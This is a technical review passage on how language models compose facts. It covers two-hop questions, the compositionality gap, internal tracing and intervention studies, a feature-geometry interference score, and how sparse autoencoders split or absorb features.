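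The lexical route uses the queried name, so retrieval depends partly on content. But this route only has to match "Alice" with an earlier "Alice", which works just as well if Alice has never been paired with Paris before. The tasks with 20 groups also used arbitrary pairings, and the positional route still worked well at both ends of the list. Its failures in the middle therefore come from the number and order of the pairs, and aren't evidence that a model can't bind a new pair.

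## Chaining facts and functions

In the Alice and Bob prompt, the text contains the answer and the model only has to find it. Other questions depend on facts that the model learned in training. To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the model needs two facts, that George Orwell wrote the book and that he was born in 1903. Researchers call this a two-hop question and write it as g(f(x)), where x is the book, f gives a book's author and g gives a person's birth year. Orwell, or f(x), is the middle entity, and his name does not appear in the question.

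Language models often fail to chain f and g even when they can apply each separately. Chaining should let a model link a book to its author's birth year even if no training text mentioned the two together. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both single questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 60 books but gives the right birth year for only 30 of them, the gap is 50 per cent.

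### How large the gap is

Press and colleagues named and measured the gap in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Models in the GPT-3 family consistently failed on combinations of facts that they knew separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement in 2025 with newer models and 18 tasks. Some tasks chain facts, such as book to author to birth year. Others chain operations, such as adding 100 and doubling the result, or finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They tested their widest range of models on four of the tasks:

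| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models and could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Larger models also did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

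The prompts may make the gap look larger than it is. Each one gave ten examples, such as a book title followed by a year, without saying what connected them, so the model also had to guess the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. Some failures may also occur because the model doesn't reliably know the individual facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer doesn't show that a model can reliably recall a fact, and proposes counting a composition failure only after a stricter check that the model knows each fact.

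Even on very easy questions, small models still do clearly worse when two steps are combined. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered at least 19 of 20 single questions for each step, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing. When wrong, they typically gave the middle entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases, the model has probably taken the first step but not the second.

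All these models are older or much smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the figures don't measure the gap in the best current systems.

### The stepwise route

A model could answer the *1984* question in one forward pass by splitting the steps across its layers. Early layers would turn the vector at "1984" into one that represents Orwell. Attention in the middle layers would carry this information to the end of the question, and later layers would use it to look up his birth year.

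In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this sequence in six LLaMA and Pythia models. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a question like this for any model that could still answer it without the song's title or without the word "performer", since that model might have got it right without using Lennon.

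To find out what a vector represented, researchers copied it into another prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity. The vectors at "Imagine" produced the middle entity in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, almost always from early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the middle entity first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

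This order fits the stepwise route, but a model can represent Lennon without using that representation to find the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the middle entity affects the answer by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

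The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a second network trained to imitate them. This network has 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. The researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer, drop the weak connections, and group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They also found a shortcut that contributed to the answer alongside this two-step path.

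Because the graph describes the imitation, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model named something other than a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

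The swap is strong evidence for composition, because the second step used whichever state the experimenters supplied. However, replacing the state with a place other than a US state sometimes required a much stronger activation to change the answer.

The tracing method takes the model's attention weights as given, so it can follow information about Texas to the end of the prompt but can't explain why attention moved it there. It also needs correction terms, which nobody can interpret, wherever the imitation differs from the original. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can chain two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

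### The direct route

A model could also go straight from *1984* to 1903, without using Orwell. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both routes, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in cases where it answered the single and combined questions correctly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to vectors from earlier layers to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible output. They scored the middle item by its best rank at any layer, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on.

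On the antonym task, the intermediate word was easy to detect. For example, the model turned "bogus" into "authentic" before producing the Spanish "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared as an intermediate step. Few cases fell between these extremes, with 82 per cent scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

A model can answer correctly without composing facts if it has memorised the answer. For example, it may give the birth year of the author of *1984* because its training text mentioned the novel and 1903 together, perhaps in a short biography of Orwell. A model that composes and a model that relies on direct associations could both have perfect scores on Orwell's known books. But suppose scholars discover that he also wrote an anonymous novel. The model that composes has to learn only this fact to give the birth year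 of the novel's author, while the other would have to learn a separate link between the novel and 1903.

In practice, accuracy is a poor guide to the route the model takes. Across tasks, it was only weakly related to how visible the middle item was (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors for its input and output tokens, predicted the route better. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one vector that they could add to the embedding of any input to get close to the output vector for its answer. The better this worked for a task, the more often the model took the direct route. The r² for this relationship was 0.65 across 12 tasks in the Llama model and averaged 0.66 across five models.

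Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relationship as a single step when training has given it this simple form, and composes when it hasn't. This is plausible, but the fit could be good for another reason. The best vector to add is the average output vector minus the average input vector. If all the answers to a task have similar vectors, as birth years might, adding this vector will give a result close to all of them, even if the result doesn't distinguish one director's birth year from another's. The correlation also fell to 0.30 when they used a different method to detect the middle item.

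Failing to see the middle item doesn't prove that the model took the direct route, either, because the logit lens can only read a vector that already resembles an output. Biran and colleagues found middle entities in early layers where this kind of readout missed them. Khandelwal and Pavlick got better evidence by intervening on the model. They copied a vector from a prompt asking for one word's antonym in German into a prompt asking for another word's antonym in Spanish. This raised the score of the first word's antonym in Spanish, although neither prompt asked for it, so the copied vector must have contained something about the antonym that the model could use to produce the Spanish word. The effects were smaller on tasks about products and companies, but they were still larger when the middle item was visible than when it wasn't.

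### When the middle entity arrives too late

Biran and colleagues propose that a model can fail to combine two facts because it finds the middle entity too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, the middle entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it could produce each fact separately but failed to combine them.

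To test the idea, researchers took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This lets the model use its early layers a second time. The method corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token.

These figures probably exaggerate how many failures come from lateness. Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. In two of the six models, the middle entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

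Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the order in which layers store facts matters. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. To control where the model stored them, they trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The model could then look up the spouse before it reached the layers that stored the birthplace. It still did little better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. If the wrong order were the only problem, even facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time.

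### Facts that the second step can't use

The result was the same in four models, including GPT-4o, without control over the layers. All of them learned the single facts almost perfectly, and their training included the two-hop answers for 450 other chains. But their accuracy on new two-hop questions was at chance unless they wrote out the steps.

Llama 3 8B did better when only one fact was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. On average, it answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing out the steps. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so missing facts don't account for many of its failures. But the successes are good evidence of composition, because no text could have linked the fictional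 woman to Scala's creator.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the middle entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", while the next step takes Hay as an input. A vector that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other.

Experiments with small transformers show how this could happen. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained a model on invented facts and on chains made from some of them. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the lower layers found the entity linking the two facts and the upper layers looked up the second fact. After very long training, the model could combine facts in new ways if it had practised chaining each of them with other facts, but it failed with facts it had seen only on their own.

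Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts and used 95 per cent of them to build the chains it practised on. The model eventually learned to answer questions whose first fact it had never practised chaining, but its accuracy stayed near chance when it had never practised chaining the second fact.

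Suppose the model learns, as an isolated fact, that Orwell was born in 1903. The lower layers can find the year, so the upper layers only have to turn its vector into an output. A linear map almost perfectly reproduced what the upper layers did with single facts. In the *1984* question, however, the upper layers receive a vector for Orwell and have to use it to find the year. They may never have learned to do this, even though the lower layers can. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up facts from internal vectors, the model improved substantially on the chains it had previously failed.

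A looped model avoids the problem by using the same layers twice, so anything it can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. Zhang and colleagues' looped model scored 84 per cent on chains in which neither fact had appeared in a chain during training. A looped Llama-style model trained on sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, scored 62 per cent on such chains. Both scores are far above the ordinary model's, which was near chance, though the lower one suggests that sharing layers doesn't remove every difficulty.

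Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer to chain such facts by changing only the training data. They repeated every fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position the second fact occupies in a two-hop question. Accuracy on chains of unpractised facts rose from near zero to perfect. It didn't rise if the practised facts lacked the extra token, or if the training data contained no two-hop examples. The task had only 200 entities and 20 relations, but the result shows that this failure isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

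The same problem appears with much larger sets of facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models for the birthday of a person's friend, in a set of 100,000 people. Models nearly always failed for a held-out group, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the idea of two roles in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the invented fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, a model can name her new country. But when asked for the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of", it may still give her old country's head of state. Shi compared the vector at the end of this phrase with the original model's vectors for each country's name in a neutral sentence. At the layer where the model finishes using the phrase to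 find the head of state, the vector was closer to the new country's than to the old country's in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 per cent after.

Shi then replaced only the vector, using the one for the new country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from below 30 per cent to about 55 per cent, so the second step worked much better once it had a suitable input. Adding a training term that pulled the phrase's representation towards this vector raised accuracy on 213 standard two-hop questions from 30 to 71 per cent. The original model had scored 54 per cent on the same chains with its own facts.

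This is a single-author preprint, and the training method requires knowing in advance which phrases will refer to the new entity. Still, the replacement experiment strongly supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion. The result also means that finding a "Japan" feature near a model's output doesn't show that the model can use Japan as the input to another step.

Putting the facts in the prompt means the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, but chaining them can remain difficult. Llama 3 8B did better than chance when Balesni and colleagues gave it the relevant facts among ten unrelated chains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The largest transformers scored about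 50 per cent, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### What written-out reasoning repairs

When a model chains two facts, writing out the entity that links them solves problems with both the timing and the format of the second lookup. If the model first writes that George Orwell wrote *1984*, the next forward pass can start looking up his birth year in its first layer, however late the model found the author. The name also appears in the same form as in an ordinary question about Orwell, which the model can already answer.

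This explains why Balesni and colleagues' models could answer when they wrote out the steps but failed when they didn't, even with the same weights. But writing out the steps isn't always enough, since o4-mini still failed on 18 per cent of the questions whose parts it could answer.

A model may not have to write out the steps in its answer. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained models to reason through supervised internal states and tested them on two-hop questions. They were about as accurate as models that write out their reasoning, and they used less computation. When the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, they were more than 20 per cent more accurate than models trained with other methods that don't write out the steps.

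## Predicting failed combinations from feature geometry

A model learns too many concepts for anyone to test every combination, so some researchers use the angles between the concepts' vectors to try to predict which combinations will fail. They start from the interference between features that are active together.

### How similar directions cause errors

Suppose that two features have directions of length 1, and that a readout measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's own direction. If the features have strengths z₁ and z₂, and the cosine between their directions is c, the readout for the first feature gives z₁ + cz₂. The second term is the interference. With active features at strength 1, the readout gives these values:

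| Active features | Correct value | Cosine of 0.1 | Cosine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If the next layer's threshold for detecting a feature is one half, there are no errors when the cosine between the two feature directions is 0.1. When the cosine is 0.6, the layer wrongly detects the first feature when only the second is active.

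As in the black-cat example, a better probe removes the error. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, the probe (1, −0.75) recovers the first feature's strength exactly when there is no noise. But this probe has a length of 1.25, so noise in the activation vector can cause an error 1.25 times as large as the noise. For directions with a cosine of c, this factor is 1/√(1 − c²). Exact recovery without noise is still possible at cosines of 0.1 and 0.99, but the factor rises from 1.005 to about 7.

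In compressed sensing, the guarantee of exact recovery for features in superposition also requires vectors without noise. Some guarantees for noisy vectors depend on the coherence of the directions, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009) used coherence in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* partly because it works for any set of directions, although finer measures give tighter guarantees when they are known.

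In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are unlikely to decode their own vectors ideally, so similar directions should cause errors in practice. They prove that if a model's linear probes differ slightly from the ideal ones, the upper bound on the extra error rises with the similarity of the active directions. For two features, the bound is proportional to √(1 + |c|), where c is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is only 41 per cent higher for identical directions than for directions at right angles. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect angles to matter, but it does not imply that a single pair will have a large effect.

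### Scoring a combination from its parts

The coherence of a whole model depends on its single worst pair of features, which may have nothing to do with the combination at hand. Lu and colleagues therefore consider only the features relevant to one combination. For n such features, they define compositional interference, or CI, as

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum covers the other features j. With two features, CI is half the absolute cosine, so it is 0.05 at a cosine of 0.1 and 0.3 at a cosine of 0.6. (Including each feature's cosine of 1 with itself would add one half to both scores and leave their order unchanged.) With three features whose cosines are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the feature that overlaps most with the others has a sum of 0.2 + 0.6, so CI is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

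For the two-hop question about *1984*, the researchers ask the model who wrote the book and, separately, what year George Orwell was born. They then compare the activation vectors at the last token of each question. The model never has to process the combined question, which could save a lot of work when there are many combinations. Testing 1,000 facts in ten languages takes 10,000 translated questions, whereas computing the scores takes only the 1,000 English questions and a sample of text in each language.

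The method still depends partly on combined questions. Lu and colleagues chose which layer to use by testing the scores on 10 per cent of the examples, for which they already knew whether the model had failed. The second single question also names Orwell, so its writer must already know the middle entity.

The raw vectors also need correction. Vectors from similar kinds of prompt cluster together, so the angle between two of them may mostly reflect the prompts' format or subject. Lu and colleagues subtract the average vector of each cluster before measuring angles. On two-hop questions, higher CI goes with more failures after this correction, but with fewer failures if the correction is skipped.

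The researchers explain the reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Higher CI goes with more failures within each pair of clusters, but the pairs differ in typical CI and difficulty. This is a good reason to centre the vectors, but it also makes the prediction depend on how the researchers draw the clusters. They did this by looking at plots for the main experiments and automatically for later ones.

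### How well the scores predict failures

The scores can be tested by correlating CI with correctness, counting right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. Another test is to rank the examples from highest to lowest CI and see how early the failures appear. PR-AUC summarises this ranking by calculating, at each failure, the share of examples up to that point that are failures, and then averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's overall failure rate.

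Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, with activation vectors of 8 to 64 units. The training sets contained between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands, repeated to keep the total at 100,000 examples. For each word, such as "jump" or "twice", they averaged the vectors at that word across the training commands. Training on more of the distinct commands moved the words' vectors closer to right angles with one another and raised accuracy, so they ranked commands only within each model.

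In the 11 models with enough failures and successes for a reliable test, CI always beat a random ranking. The gain was largest for a 12-unit model trained on 4 per cent of the commands, which failed on 30 per cent of the test commands and had a PR-AUC of 0.46. Across the 11 models, CI correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.05 to −0.28). The ranking also worked less well for commands with only two concepts, the simplest case for the theory. Many failures there seemed to come from confusing operators, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

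The next experiment used two-hop questions, mostly from Khandelwal and Pavlick's dataset, and kept only those whose single questions the model answered correctly. Here are the results for three language models, with signs set so that a negative correlation means lower accuracy at higher CI:

| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation over examples | Correlation over bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
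| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 | −0.855 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 | −0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 | −0.914 |

The last column makes the method look much better than it is. Researchers calculate it by dividing the ranked examples into bins and correlating each bin's position with its average accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions, which the method must explain to predict the result for a particular question. OLMo-7B has the weakest correlation over examples but a stronger one over bins than Llama. Llama's correlation of −0.210 over examples means that CI accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in correctness.

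A weak correlation can still help in choosing what to test, but Llama fails nearly four in five of these questions, so even a random choice finds plenty of failures. With OLMo and Qwen, accuracy didn't rise steadily over roughly the first 10 per cent of the ranking, where a tester would start. Lu and colleagues suggest that some very similar features may support each other instead of interfering. If so, CI can't distinguish the two cases, because it treats all similarity as harmful.

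In their third experiment, the researchers asked the model for facts in ten languages other than English. They treat this as composition because the model might retrieve a fact in a form close to English and then express it in the target language. The vector for a fact comes from the English question. They represent a language with many directions instead of one. They extract these directions from 8,000 text samples, and together the directions cover 99 per cent of the variation in the vectors. Since the directions are at right angles to one another, CI essentially measures the fact vector's average overlap with them.

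On Llama-3.2-3B, CI beat a random ranking in every language. Its correlation with correctness ranged from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch, where the PR-AUC was 0.419 against a failure rate of 0.219. CI also beat a random ranking in all ten languages on Llama-2-7B, though the result for Japanese wasn't statistically significant. On Qwen2.5-14B, it did so in every language except Chinese, where the PR-AUC was 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237.

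Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese. If so, the angle between an English fact and the Chinese language shouldn't matter for those facts. This is plausible, but they didn't trace how Qwen retrieved the facts. If the same idea applies to two-hop questions, which Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often answer directly, CI should work better on tasks where the middle entity can be detected inside the model than on tasks where it can't.

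The predictions were less reliable for whole topics. On Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers compared each topic's overlap with a language to the model's average accuracy on that topic in that language. The rank correlations ranged from −0.68 for Ukrainian to 0.11 for Vietnamese, and only five of the ten were significant.

### Checking whether a phrase follows from its parts

CI measures how far apart the parts are, but not whether the model combines them in a regular way. An and Du try to measure this in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how things combine. Here the mapping takes an expression to its activation vector. If it is a homomorphism, the same operation turns the vector for "jump" into the vector for "jump twice" and the vector for "walk" into the vector for "walk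 twice".

An and Du calculated the homomorphism error by training simple functions to perform the operation, then averaging the squared difference between the functions' output and the actual vector. Unlike CI, this requires vectors for the combined phrases. They trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, with one or two actions in most experiments, and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 actions.

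Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands raised the error for modifiers such as "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. Making the model deeper hardly changed either measure. A curve fitted to the averages for each amount of noise accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). This fit has the same weakness as Lu and colleagues' correlation over bins, and it covers only about five percentage points of accuracy. The extra words could also have raised the error and lowered the accuracy independently.

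An and Du also penalised this error during training, which modestly improved accuracy on new combinations and clearly lowered the error itself (p = 0.00011). However, the result is hard to interpret because of how they define the error in training. The function receives the vectors for "jump" and "twice", for example, and its target is their average. Any two vectors have an average, so a function can match this target perfectly even if the model's vectors have no compositional structure.

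The penalty may therefore have helped for another reason, such as making the vectors smaller or less varied, which tends to reduce any squared error. Comparing it with a penalty on the vectors' length would test this. The experiment shows that the penalty slightly improved accuracy in a small model, but not that a more regular way of combining words caused the improvement.

### Do small angles cause the failures?

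Lu and colleagues' results have a similar problem, since none of their experiments changes the angle between concepts' vectors. If a concept is rare or poorly learned, a model might represent it badly. That could place the concept's vector close to others and also make the model fail, even if interference did no harm.

They tested some alternative explanations on SCAN, where they had the full training data. The trend generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so CI doesn't merely pick out long commands. They also compared CI with how often a command's words appeared in training and how often they appeared together. CI had the strongest correlation with correctness in 11 of 13 settings. Commands made of more common words were slightly more likely to fail, the opposite of what we would expect if rare words caused the failures.

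But SCAN has only 13 words, none of them truly rare, so this control has little bearing on a language model's knowledge of obscure books. Lu and colleagues point out that training data for large models is usually closed or impractical to count. But OLMo-7B's training data is public, so researchers could at least check how often the relevant names appear in it.

Another control kept the training data fixed and varied only the random seed. The researchers trained 32-unit models on the same commands and kept 75 that made enough errors. For each model, they compared how well the ranking from its own vectors and the rankings from the other 74 models predicted its errors. If angles reflected only the training data, a model's own ranking should have had no advantage. On average, it did slightly better than chance, placing 34th best out of 75 rather than the expected 38th (p = 0.008).

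So the angles contain some information specific to each model, but not much. A model's own ranking beat only about 55 per cent of the rankings borrowed from other models. Most of the predictive power could therefore come from something the models share, such as the data or the difficulty of particular commands. (The models failed on only about 1.5 per cent of commands, so chance errors may also have hidden a larger advantage.)

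The models may also share a tendency to give similar vectors to words of the same kind. *Compositional Concepts* reports that concepts such as "red" and "blue" have overlapping directions, while colours and shapes are roughly at right angles. An object can be a red cube, but it can't be both red and green all over, so a small angle between two concepts may mean that they are alternatives, not that they interfere. In SCAN, Lu and colleagues found that words cluster by role when training coverage is low. So a command with two actions, such as "jump and walk", might have a high CI just because actions have similar vectors. Matching commands by the number of concepts doesn't rule this out.

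This also explains why Lake and Baroni's result for "jump" seems to show the opposite. Their network failed on "jump" when the word's vector was unlike the one for "run". Those two words should behave alike, whereas CI concerns words that the model has to combine.

The two-hop experiment on language models at least excludes questions where the model gets either fact wrong on its own. But a model can answer correctly once without recalling the fact reliably, so a stricter control would compare questions on which the model is equally confident about both facts. Comparing questions within each of the 26 two-hop datasets would also help, since some kinds of question may be harder for reasons unrelated to angles.

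In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) averaged activations from simple images to get vectors for colours and for coloured shapes. They then ran the models on photographs and replaced the part of each activation vector along one colour's direction with an equal amount along another's. The three vision-language models reported the new colour 85 to 96 per cent of the time, which is causal evidence that these directions affect what the models report.

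Savietto and colleagues also asked the models whether an image contained a particular object, such as a purple heart. When the object was present, accuracy fell as the most similar other object became more similar to it, with correlations across bins of −0.90 to −0.97. But objects with similar vectors usually share a colour or shape, which could make the search harder without any interference between vectors. The images also contained 2 to 40 objects, and a crowded image is harder to search and more likely to include something similar to the target. As in the work on language models, the researchers changed which vectors were present but not the angle between any two of them.

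To test whether interference causes the failures, researchers could change the angle between the vectors for "jump" and "around" while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They could train SCAN models on identical data, with an extra training term that pushes the two vectors apart in some models and together in others. They would have to check that the models still handle each word equally well in other commands. If interference causes the failures, pushing the vectors together should reduce accuracy on new commands that combine the two words, and have much less effect on commands that use only one. If accuracy stays the same, or falls equally on all commands with either word, something else probably causes both the angle and the failures.

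## Whether probes and sparse autoencoders recover recombinable parts

If a tool finds no reusable parts in a model's activation vectors, the model's code may not have any, or the tool may have missed them. Only a lack of reusable parts would help explain why the model fails on new combinations. Probes can also detect a reusable part that the code doesn't have, as with the colour green in a local code.

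Some codes seem to have recombinable parts. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. This held across ten examples for the model's vectors but not for the raw pixels. The test was small and covered one vision model, and the experimenters knew which parts to add. Finding the elephant and the ball from the third picture's vector alone is harder.

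### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder tries to make this discovery without labels. Researchers call each entry in its learned list a latent, which distinguishes it from the features that the model itself encodes. For an activation vector v, the autoencoder computes

s = σ(Ev + c)

v̂ = Ds + b

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies v by a matrix E, adds a constant vector c and applies a threshold σ, which in the simplest design sets negative values to zero. The result, s, lists the strength of every latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent's strength by its direction, a column of D, and adding up the results and a constant b. Training minimises

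‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. The directions are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

A sparse autoencoder's L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, can favour a single latent for "red circle" over separate latents for "red" and "circle". Suppose the model represents a red circle as the sum of a red direction and a circle direction, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate latents rebuild the vector with a strength of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single unit-length latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

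Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use three colours and three shapes to illustrate the same problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. An autoencoder with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape. With nine, it can learn one for each combination of colour and shape, so each input needs only one active latent, even though the model's representation has not changed.

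A sparse autoencoder with one latent for each coloured shape reconstructs new combinations poorly. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the autoencoder learns latents for every combination except blue squares, which never appear in its training data. Each of the eight latents adds a wrong colour or a wrong shape when used to reconstruct a blue square, and the latents can't cancel these errors because their strengths can't be negative. If we ignore the constants, the best reconstruction is an equal mixture of a blue circle, a blue triangle, a red square and a green square, which still leaves out a third of the vector's squared length. The model has separate directions for "blue" and "square", but a researcher who saw only the autoencoder's output would not know this.

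### Splitting and merging in language models

Larger autoencoders often divide a broad latent into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless if the narrower latents are easy to recognise and group together.

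Leask and colleagues moved latents between autoencoders of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, to find out what else changes with size. If adding a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller one did not capture. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other latents in larger autoencoders closely resembled several in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

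Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions (latents) that a large one had learned, to test whether these directions had parts. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

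The wrong options were random latents, so many were probably easy to rule out. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Apart from the capital E, the list of Einstein's parts would fit Max Planck almost as well, and whatever else distinguishes the two may be in the missing 45 per cent. The decomposition makes it hard to treat the "Einstein" latent as one of GPT-2's basic parts just because an autoencoder gave it one direction, but it does not show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from the parts listed. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

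Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a latent can also fail to respond in cases its description clearly covers. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder could reduce its sparsity penalty by including some of the S direction in the "short" latent and leaving the S latent off. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

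The "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for S as the S latent was, but it activated about five times as strongly on the word, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the experimenters had removed the latent's S component. So the model did have a reusable part for S and used it for "short", but the autoencoder had included that part in the "short" latent.

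A simulation supports this explanation. With four independent features and four latents, an autoencoder recovered every feature perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the more common feature into the latent for the rarer one. Absorption also appeared in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. All the language-model tests concerned first letters, so they don't show how often absorption happens with concepts such as sentiment.

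*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features, it mixes features that tend to occur together. Suppose it has a latent for "circle" but none for "red", and 80 per cent of circles are red. A latent that points only in the circle direction misses the red component of every red circle. Adding 0.8 of the red direction reduces the average squared error on circles from 0.8 to 0.16, but the latent then adds red to blue circles too.

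In hedging, the reconstruction term causes the mixing, so weakening the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it. Making the autoencoder larger reduces hedging but makes absorption and combined latents more likely. Researchers can't simply look for a size that avoids all three problems, especially as they don't know how many features a language model has.

### A test with known parts

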